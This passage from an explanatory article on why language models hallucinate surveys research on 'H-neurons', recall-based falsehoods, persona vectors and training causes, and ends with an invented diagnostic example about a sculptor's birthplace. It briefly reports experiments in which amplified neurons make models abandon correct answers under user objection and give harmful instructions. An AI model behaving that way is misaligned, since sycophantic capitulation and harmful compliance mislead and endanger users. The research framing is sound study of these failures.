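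Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more willing to accept a false premise, follow a misleading document, abandon a right answer when a user objected, and give harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons promote compliance with the user's request and that inventing an answer is one form of such compliance. The pattern had exceptions. For instance, as the factor rose, the smallest Gemma model gave in to objections more often at first and then less often.

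If the neurons caused false answers directly, switching them off should make a model more accurate. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a replication by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), identified nine such neurons in Gemma 3 4B and reports that switching them off lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%. The grading counted refusals as wrong answers, so the drop could mean that the model refused more often, as the compliance account predicts. It could also mean that the intervention slightly damaged the model. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%.

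The particular neurons selected also seem to matter less than the name "H-neurons" suggests. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 H-neurons were closely correlated with neurons that the classifier had not chosen. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, they got a partly different set each time. The classifier probably picks a few neurons from larger groups that carry the same information.

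It is less clear whether the signal is the same for every subject. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on one of six subjects and tested them on the others. On average, the classifiers scored a wrong answer above a right one 78% of the time within a subject and 56% across subjects, where chance is 50%. But the six subjects included judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code. Wrong answers to these tasks are misjudgements, which a detector of invented facts would not necessarily recognise. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between sets of factual questions, with scores of 63% to 87%.

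Gao and colleagues compared questions that a model always gets right with questions that it always gets wrong. This comparison shows only a correlation, so the neurons might respond to unfamiliar subjects and have little to do with the decision to answer. The compliance experiments make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they do not show how the neurons contribute to a particular false answer.

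### Falsehoods that look like recall

Some false answers come from the recall pathway itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, and the same association helps the model correctly answer where Obama studied.

One study ran 12,293 factual prompts through Llama 3 8B and blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name. The study classed a false answer as associated with the subject if blocking attention changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. The model gave 1,406 false answers of this kind and 7,381 that depended less on the name.

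| Measure | Associated with the subject | Not associated |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of detectors to separate false from right answers (50% is chance) | 48–69% | 86–93% |
| False answers that the model learned to refuse after training | 33% | 82% |

The associated errors had nearly the same internal pattern as correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true. A trace could therefore show that "Chicago" came from an association with Obama's name without showing that it is false. If fine-tuning has overwritten an answer, the new answer might look similar, since the model would retrieve it through the same subject.

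### Immediate and historical causes

Every answer has an immediate cause in the computation that produced it and a historical cause in the training that produced the weights. Interpretability researchers can reply to sceptics that training has no other way to affect an answer. If *s* is the text so far and *θ* the weights, then

$$P(y \mid s, \theta, \text{training history}) = P(y \mid s, \theta)$$

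Two models with the same weights give the same probabilities, no matter how developers trained them. So if a reward has taught one model to guess and another model has learned to abstain, their weights must differ, and researchers can look for the difference.

Researchers have found some internal traces of hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments that compared a model's activity when prompts asked it to show a trait with its activity when prompts asked it to suppress the trait. The difference gives a direction in the hidden states called a persona vector. Researchers extracted vectors for hallucination, evil and sycophancy, and used them to predict and control how fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour. Because the hallucination vector comes from prompts that ask for invention, it may partly reflect invention on request, which is different from an error made when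 the prompt asks for facts.

A trace can also help show when in training a mechanism formed. Gao and colleagues took the classifiers they had trained on chat models and applied them to the six corresponding base models. The classifiers predicted false answers better than chance in all six. Fine-tuning also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors within the first 0.22% of one model's pre-training, and most of them could still steer the model after post-training.

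Fine-tuning may leave the H-neurons almost unchanged but still change the signals that reach them or how later layers use their output. Therefore, finding these neurons before fine-tuning does not show that pre-training alone determines how often a chat model guesses.

A trace also does not show why training favoured the mechanism. Gao and colleagues suggest that H-neurons develop because predicting the next token rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. This is plausible, but their experiments show only that the neurons were present before fine-tuning. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change the pre-training objective or data and see whether the neurons still develop.

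The same difficulty arises with guessing. A model can stop declining questions because its fine-tuning examples gave answers to unfamiliar questions, or because reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers. Either kind of training might weaken the same link between an unfamiliar name and a refusal. A researcher who found the weakened link in the finished model would know how the model came to answer instead of refusing, but not which training stage was responsible. Copies of the model saved after each stage would show when the link weakened. The developer would have to repeat that stage with one thing changed to find out which feature of it mattered.

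### Diagnosing a false birthplace

Suppose a chat model writes a long biography of a Norwegian sculptor and says she was born in Oslo, when she was actually born in Bergen. The following four tests illustrate how a developer might look for the cause. The sculptor and the results are invented, and nobody has established these tests as a diagnostic procedure.

| Test | Result | Cause it favours | Another cause with the same result |
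|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model as it was before fine-tuning | "Bergen" | Fine-tuning damaged the fact or access to it | The earlier model's prompt made recall easier |
| | "Oslo" | Pre-training left a gap or a false association | The model stored the fact but could not reach it |
| Ask the chat model in a fresh context | "Bergen" | Something earlier in the biography misled the model | An unlucky random draw |
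| Sample many answers at several temperatures | "Bergen" at zero, sometimes "Oslo" at 1 | Random sampling | Fine-tuning reduced the lead of "Bergen" |
| | Many different cities | The model has no stored birthplace and guesses | The model stored the fact but could not reach it |
| | Almost always "Oslo" | A false association from pre-training | Interference from fine-tuning |
| Ask again with a stated penalty for errors | "I don't know" | A habit of guessing despite a warning sign | The new wording makes the model decline everything |
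| | "Oslo" | The model has no sign that it may be wrong | The model ignores the stated penalty |

Further checks can separate some of these pairs. If the chat model outputs "Bergen" in a fresh context, the developer can return to the original biography, cut it off just before the birthplace and read the next-token probabilities. If "Bergen" has 75% and "Oslo" 20%, an unlucky draw is a good explanation. If "Oslo" has 90%, the earlier text is the more likely cause. The developer could then remove suspect sentences, such as a false claim that she grew up near the royal palace, one at a time.

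A model that names many different cities may still have the right one in its weights. The developer could give it an encyclopedia article about the sculptor, cut off before the sentence with her birthplace, as Calderon and colleagues did, or let it reason before answering. If it then answers "Bergen" consistently, the fact was in its weights but the model was failing to recall it. If it doesn't, the fact is probably missing, although the *Inside-Out* results show that even many failed attempts don't prove this.

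The penalty test needs a comparison with questions that the model answers correctly. If the penalty makes the model decline those as well, its "I don't know" about the sculptor is weak evidence of what caused the error. If the model still answers the sculptor question despite the penalty, the result is just as hard to interpret, because small models often ignore such rules. Missing knowledge and a habit of guessing can also both contribute to the same error, since a model that has no birthplace stored gives a false one only if it answers anyway.

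Suppose the earlier model outputs "Bergen" in 19 of 20 attempts, while the chat model outputs "Oslo" in a fresh context at every temperature, even under a penalty. Damage from fine-tuning is then the best explanation. The fresh context rules out earlier text as the cause, and the error's persistence at every temperature rules out random sampling. A gap in pre-training doesn't fit the earlier model's answers. Examining the network's internals could add detail, such as whether "Oslo" depends on the sculptor's name or whether a probe still ranks "Bergen" first.

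Even this would not identify the training examples responsible. The developer might suspect a set of questions about artists with similar names, many of them born in Oslo. They could test this directly by repeating the fine-tuning without those questions and asking for the sculptor's birthplace again. Outside researchers can seldom do this for a commercial model because it requires the original data and another training run.
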